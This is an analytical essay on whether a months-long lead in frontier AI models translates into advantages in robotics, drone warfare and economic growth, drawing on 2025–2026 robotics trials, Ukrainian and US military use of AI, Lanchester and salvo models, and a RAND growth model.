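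This points towards short leads, because a follower that learns the methods can train a comparable model without matching the leader's spending. But a laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, so it relies more on what it can learn from others. Chip controls therefore lengthen a lead mainly when the leader also keeps its methods secret. Chinese developers have stayed within a year of the frontier through four years of controls, which suggests that American laboratories have not kept enough of their methods secret. Unless they start to, better methods will keep helping the follower catch up.

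The leader can also keep whole models to itself. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model, at first only to selected organisations. If a laboratory uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, while its rival releases at once, public comparisons understate the lead by three months. Competitors can't distil a withheld model because they can't query it. If the model also speeds up its owner's research, the lead could grow without outsiders noticing.

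A laboratory that keeps a model secret can't sell it to customers or learn from how they use it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could use direct training on users' feedback to pull ahead of open-weight models in at least one technical area. A company that kept its best model secret for long would give up some of that advantage, as well as revenue it could spend on chips.

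The top closed models of early December 2026 offer a test of whether leads are getting longer. At an eight-month lag, the longest in the table, a Chinese model should match them on unpublished tests by August 2027. If none has by December 2027, and the next generation takes even longer to match, leads are getting longer. A single late release from Z.AI or Moonshot would not be enough to show this.

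## Whether better models make better robots

The lead of three to eight months is in large language models, which learn mostly from text and images and produce text or code. Robots benefit from it only if a better language model also helps them move, grip and place things. A better model could do this in three main ways.

### Three ways to pack a bracket

Suppose a carmaker wants a humanoid robot to pick metal brackets out of a bin and put them in a tray in the order the assembly line needs them.

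The language model can act as a planner. It uses the order list and camera image to work out which bracket comes next, then instructs a simpler controller to fetch it. It checks the tray before giving the next instruction. Google DeepMind (2025) divided the work this way in its Gemini Robotics 1.5 models. One model plans, tracks progress and can search Google, while the other turns each instruction into movement. A better planner should handle an empty bin or a wrong label better, but it can't improve the robot's grip.

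A language model can also become part of the controller. Engineers start with a model that can already recognise objects and interpret instructions. A person then steers the robot through the job by remote control, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training adjusts the model's parameters until it can predict the person's next movement from an image and an instruction. The resulting robot control model may recognise a type of bracket that was not in the demonstrations, because its earlier training included many pictures, but most of its gripping ability comes from the demonstrations.

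Engineers may instead use the language model only during development, to write the software that connects the cameras to the arm, build a simulated bin for training the controller, or design a gripper that suits the bracket. A better model then lets them get the robot working sooner, though the robot itself may be no better.

### 96% on a Mercedes line

In November 2026 Google DeepMind described a trial of the bracket job with Mercedes-Benz and the American robot maker Apptronik on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid succeeded 96% of the time. One Gemini model kept track of the job, and a robot control model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. DeepMind also tested the control model on more than 200 laboratory tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box. Depending on the task, its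 success rate was 30% to 100% higher than its predecessor's, and it worked 20% to 30% faster.

The factory result is promising but hard to judge, because DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial ran or how fast the line was moving. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. It also matters what counts as a success. If the figure refers to single brackets and a tray holds ten, the chance of filling a tray without a mistake is

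0.96^10 ≈ 0.66

or about two in three. To get 99% of trays right, the robot would have to succeed with 99.9% of brackets, so its failures would have to fall from one in 25 to one in 1,000. A robot that notices a failed grip can try again, and this is one place where a good planner helps.

科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) reports that Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said a few weeks of extra training had improved the model's performance considerably, and that performance dropped little when the model moved to the real line. A few weeks is short even compared with a three-month lead. But the robot learned only one of the hundreds of jobs in a car plant. The trial also can't separate the benefit of a better language model from that of practice.

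### Language models at the controls

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring what the language model contributes in *Claude plays robotics*, which Anthropic published in July. They connected several general-purpose language models to a simulated arm, a simulated humanoid, and simulated and real robot dogs, and varied how much of the movement the language model had to handle itself. When it had to choose each movement, they paused the simulation until it responded.

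| What the language model did | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chose each movement of an arm | Kitchen jobs, such as putting a plate on a stove | 0% to 5.5% success |
| The same, with a pointer that identified objects and gave their distance | Ten of the kitchen jobs | Best model rose from 6% to 32% |
| Wrote a control program | Balance a robot dog | Nearly two seconds |
| Tried to raise a fallen humanoid | Stand up | No model succeeded |
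| Steered a ready-made walking controller | Eleven navigation tests with a robot dog | Up to 54 points out of 100 |
| Supervised a robot control model | Kitchen jobs | Much better than the language model alone |

The overall score more than tripled, from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released about eleven months later. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and the gain is some of the best evidence that a general lead carries over to robots. But the starting score was low, and the improvement was much steadier when a trained controller handled the details of movement. Berman and colleagues also found that a score depends as much on the robot and its controls as on the language model.

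On familiar kitchen jobs, the robot control model did better alone than under any language model's supervision. Mythos Preview overrode it too often and did worse than two older Claude models. But Mythos Preview completed some of the three new jobs that the control model could not do at all, although the overall gain was small. A lead in language models may therefore be worth more in a warehouse where the goods keep changing than on a production line that repeats one job.

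In a real office building, none of the models that Berman and colleagues tried could steer the robot dog around a loop of corridors. One walked it into a small bin, which the robot then dragged along with its leg. Another steered it towards the target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

The evidence is stronger for language models as engineers. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) randomly divided eight Anthropic employees, none of them experts in robotics, into two teams of four that spent a day in August 2025 programming robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks and the other completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. The biggest difference came in connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors, where online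 advice misled the other team.

With two small teams, some of that difference could be luck. The follow-up, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), found a gap too large for luck to explain easily. Claude Opus 4.7 worked almost alone, while a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. It averaged under ten minutes for four tasks that had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without it 361. In August 2025, the best Claude model could not connect to the robot without human help.

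In the example of the million drones, AI made programming ten times faster. Here, AI was 19 times faster than people using an older model and 38 times faster than people using none. A follower less than a year behind would still have needed a team to do the work that the leader had automated. But that team could have finished in an afternoon, so the leader gains only a few hours on a job this small. The gain should be larger on a project that takes engineers a year.

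Claude still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to get it there. People steering the robot by hand managed this after some practice, because they could see the ball drift and correct the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked, and Ilie and colleagues think Claude could do the same with more time and better tools.

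### A hundred thousand years of reading

Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet, but nobody had been recording how much force it takes to pull a bracket out of a tangled pile. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text a large language model learns from. At 240 words a minute, day and night, that is roughly 13 trillion words.

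In November 2025 the American company Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours of recordings of physical tasks, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate it would need nearly 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's figure. The comparison is crude, because an hour of video holds far more information than an hour of reading, and a robot that packs brackets doesn't need training data as broad as the internet. Still, the shortage of recordings explains why companies that can download a good language model also pay people to be filmed doing tasks such as folding towels.

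More training data helps robots, but its variety matters as much as its amount. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 tests on real robots. Performance in unfamiliar places improved roughly as a power law with the number of different rooms and objects in the training data. More demonstrations with the same objects in the same room soon stopped helping. For two simple tasks, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for robots to succeed about 90% of the time in new places.

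Getting from 90% to 99.9% could be much harder. Suppose the failure rate falls with the amount of varied data, N, as

failure rate = c / √N

where c is a constant. Four times the data then halves the failures. To cut them from one in 25 to one in 1,000, as the trays of brackets might require, a company would need 1,600 times as much data. The square root is an assumption, and some tasks will improve faster. Robots can also learn from their own successes and failures instead of from demonstrations, which may be a cheaper way to remove the last errors.

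Touch is the most disputed gap. Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT, wrote in a 2025 essay that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors and that engineers have no tradition of recording touch data. He doubts that robots can learn dexterity from video. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who had proposed a set of hard household tests for humanoids, expected some of them, including putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter, to require a sense of force. The American company Physical Intelligence completed those tests with cameras alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson admitted that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. His concession is significant because he chose the tests himself, but passing a test is much easier than doing the job all day.

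### Slow thinkers and clumsy fingers

The largest models are too slow to control a robot's joints. Berman and colleagues estimate that real-time control of the legged robots requires about 83 commands a second, while the language models they tested produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The models would have to become 200 to 400 times faster. The MIT essay *Robot-Use Agents* cites internet delays as a second obstacle, though its author suspects engineers will overcome both.

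For now, robots mostly use smaller models for movement. Google DeepMind (2026) offers one that runs on the robot and can adapt to a new type of robot with a few hours of data. Even for planning, the biggest model may not be the best choice. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that its planning model can pick out the right moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. That is close to the results of much larger models, at four times the speed. A lead in large models is still useful because the owner of the best one can use it to train better small models, but some of the lead disappears when the model has to be small and fast.

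Hands are a separate problem. In July 2026 DeepMind tested the previous Gemini Robotics model with a five-fingered hand and with two-fingered grippers, and Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the results:

| Hand | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Five fingers | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Five fingers | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Five fingers | Closing a ziplock bag | 40% |
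| Five fingers | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Five fingers | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| Two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 90% |
| Two-fingered grippers | Sorting various tools into kits | 79% |
| Two-fingered grippers | General picking and placing | 74% |

Unscrewing a bulb is much easier than screwing one in, because the thread is already aligned. A language model can explain this well and still not help a robot screw in the bulb.

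### Dancing for the chancellor

When the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, visited China in February 2026, Xi Jinping greeted him with humanoid robots that danced and sparred in unison. Irdi, who describes the scene for the German Marshall Fund, thinks such a scripted performance is weak evidence of how ready the robots are for work.

Dancing and running are mainly problems of controlling the robot's own body. Engineers know its weight and the strength of its motors, and they can have it practise millions of times in simulation before it tries the movements on a real floor. A bracket in a factory bin may be oily, upside down or caught on another bracket, and simulators are much worse at predicting what happens when a robot's finger pushes it. A robot that runs well has good motors and good balance, which are also useful in a factory, but it may still be unable to empty the bin.

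### Whether China's robots give it better data

China expects to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. If they all recorded useful work around the clock, they would produce Goldberg's 100,000 years of data in a year. They are producing far less, partly because so many of them perform on stage, and repeating the same dance adds almost no variety to the data. A maker also learns nothing from a robot it has sold unless the customer sends back the recordings.

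The most useful recordings at present come from people who demonstrate jobs on purpose. This somewhat favours China, where robots are cheap and government data centres are among the buyers. American companies also record demonstrations at their own sites. Apptronik, for example, collects training data with Google DeepMind at a site of about 8,400 square metres in Austin, Texas (Abdullahi, 2026, *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*). China's advantage would become much larger if tens of thousands of its robots took on varied factory work.

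Direct comparisons of Chinese and American robot control models are rare. RoboChallenge, which the Chinese robotics company Dexmal and the AI platform Hugging Face launched in 2025, tests models on real robot arms in 30 tabletop tasks. In January 2026, a model from the Chinese company Spirit AI succeeded in 50% of its attempts, and π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 43%. Each model made about 300 attempts, so chance could explain the gap. π0.5 was also the older model, and Physical Intelligence had already published a better one. The result suggests that the American lead in language models had not produced a large lead in robot control, though it doesn't show that China was ahead.

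One reason may be that a robot control model doesn't need a frontier model as its base. Physical Intelligence built its first, π0, on an open-weight Google model with three billion parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards. A Chinese company can download the same base, or use a Chinese one, and train it on its own demonstrations.

### Binder and the roboticists

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also run a robot, and bases this partly on the history of remote control. People began using remotely operated arms to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build structures under water and perform surgery. Binder also points out that amputees have farmed and welded with a two-fingered hook that has no sense of touch. If a skilled mind can do so much with a crude tool, robots are held back by the lack of such a mind. A robot in a factory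 designed for machines would not need human hands either, because engineers could mount a drill or screwdriver directly on its arm.

Brooks has argued almost the opposite. The forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes him from an article by Samuel Greengard: "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." This now looks too strong as a general statement, since language models have become good at programming robots and are improving as planners. His doubts about touch are harder to dismiss, because a language model has learned about objects mostly from text and lacks the lifetime of handling them that the person operating a remote arm has.

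Much of the disagreement depends on what "every remote job" includes. If it includes steering a robot arm from another room, Binder is right by definition, but an AI would have to learn to control robots before it could do every remote job. If it means office work, his claim is a prediction, and language models were still far from fulfilling it in July 2026, when the best score for those that moved an arm directly was 5.5%. A country could therefore lead in automating office work and still need years to get good robots. Automated researchers might shorten that wait by finding ways for robots to learn from much less data.

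Commercial use will show whether robots are reliable enough to pay for. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). But a successful rollout would not show how much the language model contributed to it.

A controlled experiment could test how much a better language model improves robots. Equally skilled teams would get the same robots, demonstrations and computing power, but one would use the best language model available and another would use a model a year older. Each team would have a month to prepare its robots for twenty unfamiliar factory jobs, using the language model however it liked for planning, control and engineering. The robots would then work full shifts for a month while the factory measured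 correct parts per hour and the time people spent intervening when robots failed. Finally, the team with the older model would try again with ten times as many demonstrations. If it still did worse, a year's lead in language models would matter more than a tenfold advantage in robot data. If it did better, a country with enough robots and people to train them could make up for being a year behind.

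## What AI has changed in drone warfare

Both armies in Ukraine use AI in their drones. So far it has made the pilot's job easier without replacing the crew, and almost every drone still needs a pilot. A strike with one small attack drone typically takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Besides the pilot, somebody watches the sensors and the enemy's jamming, somebody prepares the explosive charge, and a commander decides whether to attack.

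### A small computer or a long cable

The most common use of AI is to finish an attack after jamming has cut the radio link. The pilot picks the target, and software on the drone steers it over the last stretch. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that small models suit such tasks because the tasks are specific and predictable, so the drone needs little memory or processing power. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found in March 2025 that Ukrainian companies train these models on small collections of images and often start from free software. That report puts the price of one company's guidance add-on at $50 to $100, while Steckler puts it at $300.

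Drones usually carry object-recognition models, which are very different from frontier models. Steckler reports that these object-recognition models have more or less stopped improving on the leading tests. Models that can reason about what they see take far longer to decide than a battle allows, and for now they work mostly in simulations and demonstrations. A country whose language models are eight months ahead may therefore have no better guidance in its small drones than a country that started from the same free software. Its engineers might write and test new versions faster, but they would still need footage of the enemy's vehicles and camouflage, and the armies doing the fighting have most of it.

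Both armies also avoid jamming without AI, by controlling a growing number of their drones through a thin optical cable, which no jammer can block. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) gives a rough estimate that 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian ones use such cables. The cable is only a partial substitute for better software, because it limits how far a drone can fly and doesn't help an unskilled pilot. But it does let an army with poor software overcome jamming.

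### From one hit in seven to three in four

The best-known estimate of what AI adds comes from the same 2025 CSIS report, which put the share of drones that reach their target at about 10–20% without autonomous navigation and 70–80% with it. An army that used to send eight or nine drones at a target could then send one or two.

These figures come from interviews rather than trials. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, including some companies that sell guidance systems, agreed that the figures were about right. Reaching the target means hitting any part of it, which may damage a tank without destroying it.

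Taking the middle of each range, AI raises a drone's chance of hitting from 15% to 75%, a fivefold increase. But the most skilled pilots told CSIS that they already succeeded 30–50% of the time, so their gain is closer to double. AI therefore helps most when an army has plenty of drones but too few good pilots. It also lowers the cost of each hit. A $500 drone that hits 15% of the time costs about $3,300 per hit. With a $300 AI add-on and a 75% success rate, that falls to about $1,070.

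Ukraine bought few drones with AI at first. In 2024 it ordered 10,000, or about one in every 200 drones it built that year. The war newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range attack drones and 2026 for those that fly further behind the front. A defence source quoted in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) said that by the summer of 2026 Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, a longer-range American-made model, in three months, and that most of those strikes used AI guidance.

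Newer official data point the same way but don't show how large the effect is. In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI* that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It gave no absolute number, so these strikes could still be a small share of the total. For comparison, Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* reports almost 820,000 successful strikes confirmed on video in 2025. That is about one for every five drones Ukraine makes in a year, near the top of the range for drones without AI. This ratio is crude because bombers fly more than one mission and some drones are never flown.

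The ministry also ran what it called the first large test of automatic guidance under common rules. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving armoured vehicle while the pilot's hands were off the controls, and six of them hit it at least twice. If a drone succeeds 75% of the time, its chance of two or more hits in three attempts is

3 × 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.75³ ≈ 0.84

so about six of the seven companies should pass. The result fits the 2025 estimate well, but seven companies are too few to rule out a rate of 60% or 90%, and a vehicle on a test range is easier to hit than one under trees with soldiers shooting at the drone.

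Russia is not far behind. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026. Some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. They use small computers that cost about $100, which controls on advanced AI chips can do little to restrict. Kryzhanivska also cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia attacks cities in daylight partly to tune its guidance systems.

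How autonomous these weapons are depends on the definition. *Defining Autonomy* argues that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can take a goal and work out everything else for itself, although elsewhere it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". A drone that recognises a truck and dives at it meets the looser definition but not the stricter one. The ministry says that in Ukraine a person still decides on every strike.

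### Five thousand targets a day

Frontier models have had a much more direct role in headquarters. The United States used its Maven system in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 and stopped on 8 April. AI tools combined intelligence, helped rank targets and assembled groups of aircraft and weapons to strike them, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Paul Scharre (2026), a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, thinks this was probably the first significant use of large language models in battle. Planners often redirected aircraft to new targets mid-flight, and AI helped them keep up with the changes.

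Maven went from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 with Claude, which is among the clearest cases of a language model speeding up military work. The figures come from one official, however, and don't show how many of the targets were correct.

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Without AI, staff could have prepared fewer than 100 targets a day. Image recognition alone raised that to 1,000, nearly three times the number struck. On average, then, image recognition had already removed the bottleneck. Much of the extra capacity that Claude provided exceeded what the available aircraft and weapons could use, and a model that could process 20,000 targets a day would not have led to more strikes. Claude may have helped more on the busiest days, or in checking targets that planners then rejected.

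Steckler judges that the faster targeting brought no strategic success and did not change how the United States fights. He compares the bombing with Vietnam, where hundreds of thousands of attack sorties were a poor measure of progress. Iran kept firing throughout. *Losing the War of the Future* (Scharre, Foreign Affairs, 2026) counts over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones launched at countries in the region, at least eight American aircraft destroyed or damaged, and seven American service members killed. In June the Iranian government was still in power and still had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz. Bombing may never have been able to achieve the war's aims, so the failure can't be blamed on software. Still, the United States could not force the result it wanted on Iran, despite having the world's best models and far stronger armed forces.

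Part of the trouble was that defence cost far more than attack. Scharre puts an Iranian Shahed attack drone at $35,000, or $7,000 by some recent estimates, and the Patriot missile that shoots it down at $4 million. The United States used about half its Patriots and 50% to 80% of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles, and replacing them will take years.

AI may help more in defence against drones than in attack, because a defender has only moments to react. The American Merops system uses AI and fires interceptor drones that cost about $15,000 each. That is less than half the higher estimate of a Shahed's cost, but twice the lower one. According to Ukraine's defence ministry, another system has been tested in combat and automates 95% of an interception once an operator has chosen the target (UNN, *Next-generation interceptors*). In May 2026 Ukrainian interceptor drones of all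 kinds destroyed over 3,500 Russian drones.

Iran sold thousands of Shahed drones to Russia, which has since built tens of thousands more from the design. The United States also copied it for LUCAS. Two of the world's strongest military powers thus took a weapon from a country that leads in neither AI nor aircraft, because it was cheap, it worked and any competent factory could make it.

### What numbers are worth

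*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND study published in January 2026, examines quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. According to ScienceBlog's summary, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, the study assumes that AI has removed human brainpower as a bottleneck. It therefore considers AI well beyond what is in use in Ukraine.

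For quantity against quality, they use a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War. Suppose two forces, A and B, can all shoot at one another. If each member of A knocks out a enemies an hour, and each member of B knocks out b, the losses are

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Under these equations, aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. The sides are therefore evenly matched when aA² = bB², and a force's strength is its individual effectiveness times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a force that doubles in size fires twice as many shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over twice as many targets. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, published by the US Army War College, says that a force twice as large used to be twice as powerful, and that machine guns and artillery made it four times as deadly.

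Under this law, a smaller force needs much better weapons to make up for its numbers. A force half as large as its enemy needs four times the effectiveness to match it, and a force a tenth as large needs a hundred times. The table compares this with a simpler linear law, under which strength is effectiveness times numbers.

| The enemy has | Effectiveness needed, square law | Effectiveness needed, linear law |
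|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 4 times | 2 times |
| 3 times as many | 9 times | 3 times |
| 8 times as many | 64 times | 8 times |
| 10 times as many | 100 times | 10 times |

Guidance that makes each drone five times as effective would offset an enemy with about 2.2 times as many drones under the square law, or five times as many under the linear law. In the million-drone example, the leader's rival had eight times as many drones, so this guidance would not be enough under either law.

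RAND's historical example is the German Me 262 of the Second World War, the first jet fighter in service. It was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D, a propeller plane, but by the square law three times as many P-51Ds would have matched it. ScienceBlog illustrates this with 300 superb autonomous jets against 950 cheaper ones. If the superb jets are nine times as effective, 900 cheaper jets would match them, so 950 would win, but by the same equations only about 300 of the 950 would survive.

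Whether that is a good bargain depends on price. The cheaper force wins on cost when its weapons are cheaper by more than the square root of the quality gap. For a gap of nine to one, they must be more than three times cheaper, and RAND estimates that a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 would cost 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20. Robots also save on pilot training, and an air force can store them for years like missiles. The argument is weakest where it relies on RAND's suggestion that nine to one is about the best anyone can achieve against a capable enemy. Someone who expects AI to compress decades of weapons research into a few years will not accept a limit taken from 1945. At a hundred to one, the cheaper side would need ten times as many aircraft, and a price ratio of 4.7 would not be enough to offset that.

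The square law fails when its assumptions do, and with drones this happens often:

- **Not everyone can fight at once.** In a narrow valley, or when radio channels limit how many drones can fly together, extra drones wait their turn and the linear law is closer to the truth.
- **Targets are hidden.** If soldiers fire into an area without seeing the enemy, a larger enemy force gives them more to hit, which cancels part of the benefit of numbers.
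- **One weapon stops many.** A jammer that disables every drone within range does not care how many there are.
- **Weapons are single-use.** A drone that explodes on its target doesn't stay to fight on, so the continuous exchange of fire in the equations never takes place.

For single-use weapons, analysts often prefer the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, a US Navy officer who studied missile battles between ships. In these equations, each side launches a group of missiles, and the defender shoots down as many as it can. An attack does no damage until it exceeds the defender's limit, and every missile beyond that limit gets through. Numbers still matter a great deal, but so does timing, which software can improve.

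### Decoys, commanders and old code

In RAND's other three competitions, slightly better AI helps a side less than one might expect. Better sensors and faster analysis help an army find its enemy, but they also help the enemy hide. Burdette and colleagues imagine "fog of war machines", AI systems that move decoys, send false radio traffic and time real movements for when no satellite is overhead. Steckler recounts how US Marines have already got past an AI surveillance camera with simpler tricks, hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

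The study also points out that combining reports from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This argument is weaker than it seems, because computers solve many NP-hard problems well enough in practice. The more convincing argument is that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have. If one side can produce a hundred plausible decoys for every real tank, the other needs more sensors at least as much as a better model.

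According to RAND, even with AI, armies should keep the present arrangement, in which senior commanders set the goal and local units choose how to reach it, because headquarters and frontline units each know things the other does not. RAND expects neither a single brilliant machine general nor swarms that decide everything for themselves. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, expects faster change and has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

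In cyber conflict, an attacker needs to find only one flaw in the millions of lines of code a defender has to protect. RAND thinks AI could eventually favour the defender by writing software with far fewer flaws, though the AI systems would themselves become targets. Until organisations have replaced their old code, a model that is good at finding flaws is dangerous immediately, because an attacker can use it without building a factory or training many soldiers. Scharre says Anthropic and OpenAI held back their latest models to give defenders a head start. He quotes an April 2026 estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that similar abilities would be openly available in 12 to 18 months. Even a six-month lead matters more in cyber conflict than in any other part of drone warfare, because drones depend on networks that an enemy can break into.

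Burdette and coauthors advise the US military to use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". ScienceBlog reports that their study also concluded that the advantage might go to whoever manages the transition best, rather than whoever has the cleverest algorithm.

### Whether swarms would reward better software

Scharre argues that drones and AI are making opponents more evenly matched. Cheap drones are on sale everywhere and need no special technology. Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, which he calls "essentially technological parity", and he expects non-state armed groups to get similar tools. He also cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that the two sides in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology. With equipment that similar, methods decided who won. Scharre would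 still like to extend the American lead from three months to 18, so that the US military has more time to adopt new AI. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports, because an army with more computing power can use AI more widely even if its rival's models are just as good. But he expects all this to bring only "a small lead in what will be a constant race".

Scharre also expects drones to operate in swarms, which might undermine the levelling. A swarm is a group of drones that communicate and divide the work among themselves, so that one person can command hundreds or thousands. He thinks swarms will react faster and coordinate better than human pilots ever could. If so, the side with the better coordination software might beat a larger number of individually piloted drones.

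Drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions in Ukraine. *Defining Autonomy* therefore treats the software that connects sensors, assigns targets and tracks every drone as the real weapon. It predicts that the first country to build such software for autonomous warfare will gain an advantage comparable to having the first nuclear weapon.

The benefit of coordinating drones depends on the problem. Suppose a defence can shoot down 100 drones at a time and then reload. If 1,000 drones arrive in ten groups of 100, none gets through, but if they all arrive together, 900 do. Arriving together takes little more than a shared timetable, which any army can manage. It also matters less if the defence runs short of interceptors, because the defence will then fail against the ten groups too.

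Dividing targets among drones is more demanding, and software can improve it only up to a limit. If 300 drones each choose at random among 300 targets, and every drone hits, they will strike about 190 different targets and waste the remaining attacks on targets already destroyed. Perfect coordination would raise that to 300, an improvement of 58%, and a program a year older might achieve most of that gain. Better software could provide a larger advantage if the enemy kept moving, jamming and setting out decoys, because the swarm would have to change its plan faster than the enemy did.

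Nobody has fielded such a swarm yet. CSIS found only small experiments in Ukraine in early 2025. According to Steckler, swarms still need at least one pilot and can be jammed in their own ways. In January 2026, the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes drone guidance, called the state of swarming "overstated".

Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, is the closest thing to a real test of whether a software lead is decisive. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers, and it grew as units asked for more. Even Russian military theorists count it as a Ukrainian advantage, and Moscow is building its own version, called Svod. Delta has helped Ukraine hold off a larger army, which suggests that software matters, but it has not won the war. It also didn't come from a lead in frontier models. The US Army secretary told senators that Delta joins every drone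 and sensor in one network, while the United States, which has the best models, still has several systems that don't work together. Lack of money is unlikely to be the reason. The Pentagon group that replaced Replicator started with $225 million, and its budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion.

Software may be harder to copy than the drone that carries it. Ukrainian companies told CSIS that an enemy can reproduce a captured drone in weeks, but encryption makes its software much harder to reverse-engineer. But Russia was using its own guidance software over Kyiv by the end of 2026, without needing to decrypt anyone else's.

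Both armies film their strikes, so they have much of the evidence needed to settle the disagreement. They could count how many drones they use per target destroyed each month, and compare piloted drones, AI-guided drones and coordinated groups. If one side's new coordination software cut the number of drones per target to a quarter and the other side matched it within three months, Scharre would be right that such advantages don't last. If the gap lasted two years while both sides had similar drones and similar amounts of data, that would support the weight *Defining Autonomy* gives to software. To attribute the gap to a lead in AI models, someone would also have to show that engineers with last year's frontier model could not have written the same program.

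## Whether an economic lead would widen or close

Better drone software helps an army only until the enemy matches it. An economic lead could last longer if the income from it funded further growth. In February 2026 the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma published a model of two economies after AGI arrives. He used it to study when the gap between them would shrink, as most technological leads have, and when it would become self-reinforcing and give one economy a decisive advantage.

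### Three gaps that feed one another

Sytsma tracks the leader's advantage in AI quality, in how widely its economy uses AI, and in the computing hardware it has for running AI. Most of these gaps shrink on their own, because rivals copy good technology, slow adopters catch up, and chips go out of date.

But the gaps can also widen one another. Better AI gives firms a reason to use more of it, and heavy use produces data and experience that improve the AI. A richer country can buy more chips and data centres, so its firms can use more AI and make the country richer still. Better AI may also speed up AI research directly, which would widen the technology gap further.

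In the equations, each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means equality, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Once the head start is over, and if investment responds quickly, the equations are

dx/dt = λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = λz·z + ρ·x − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = λh·h + μ·y

y = x + min(z, h)

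Here x is the gap in technology, z the gap in use, h the gap in hardware and y the gap in income. A negative λ makes a gap shrink over time, and a positive λ makes it grow faster as it gets larger. For example, if λx is −0.14, the technology gap halves in about five years. The term β is the effect of use on technology, ρ is the effect of technology on use, and μ is the effect of extra income on hardware. The τ term holds back use when use gets ahead of the hardware. During the head start, the leader also gains a fixed amount each year in technology, use and hardware.

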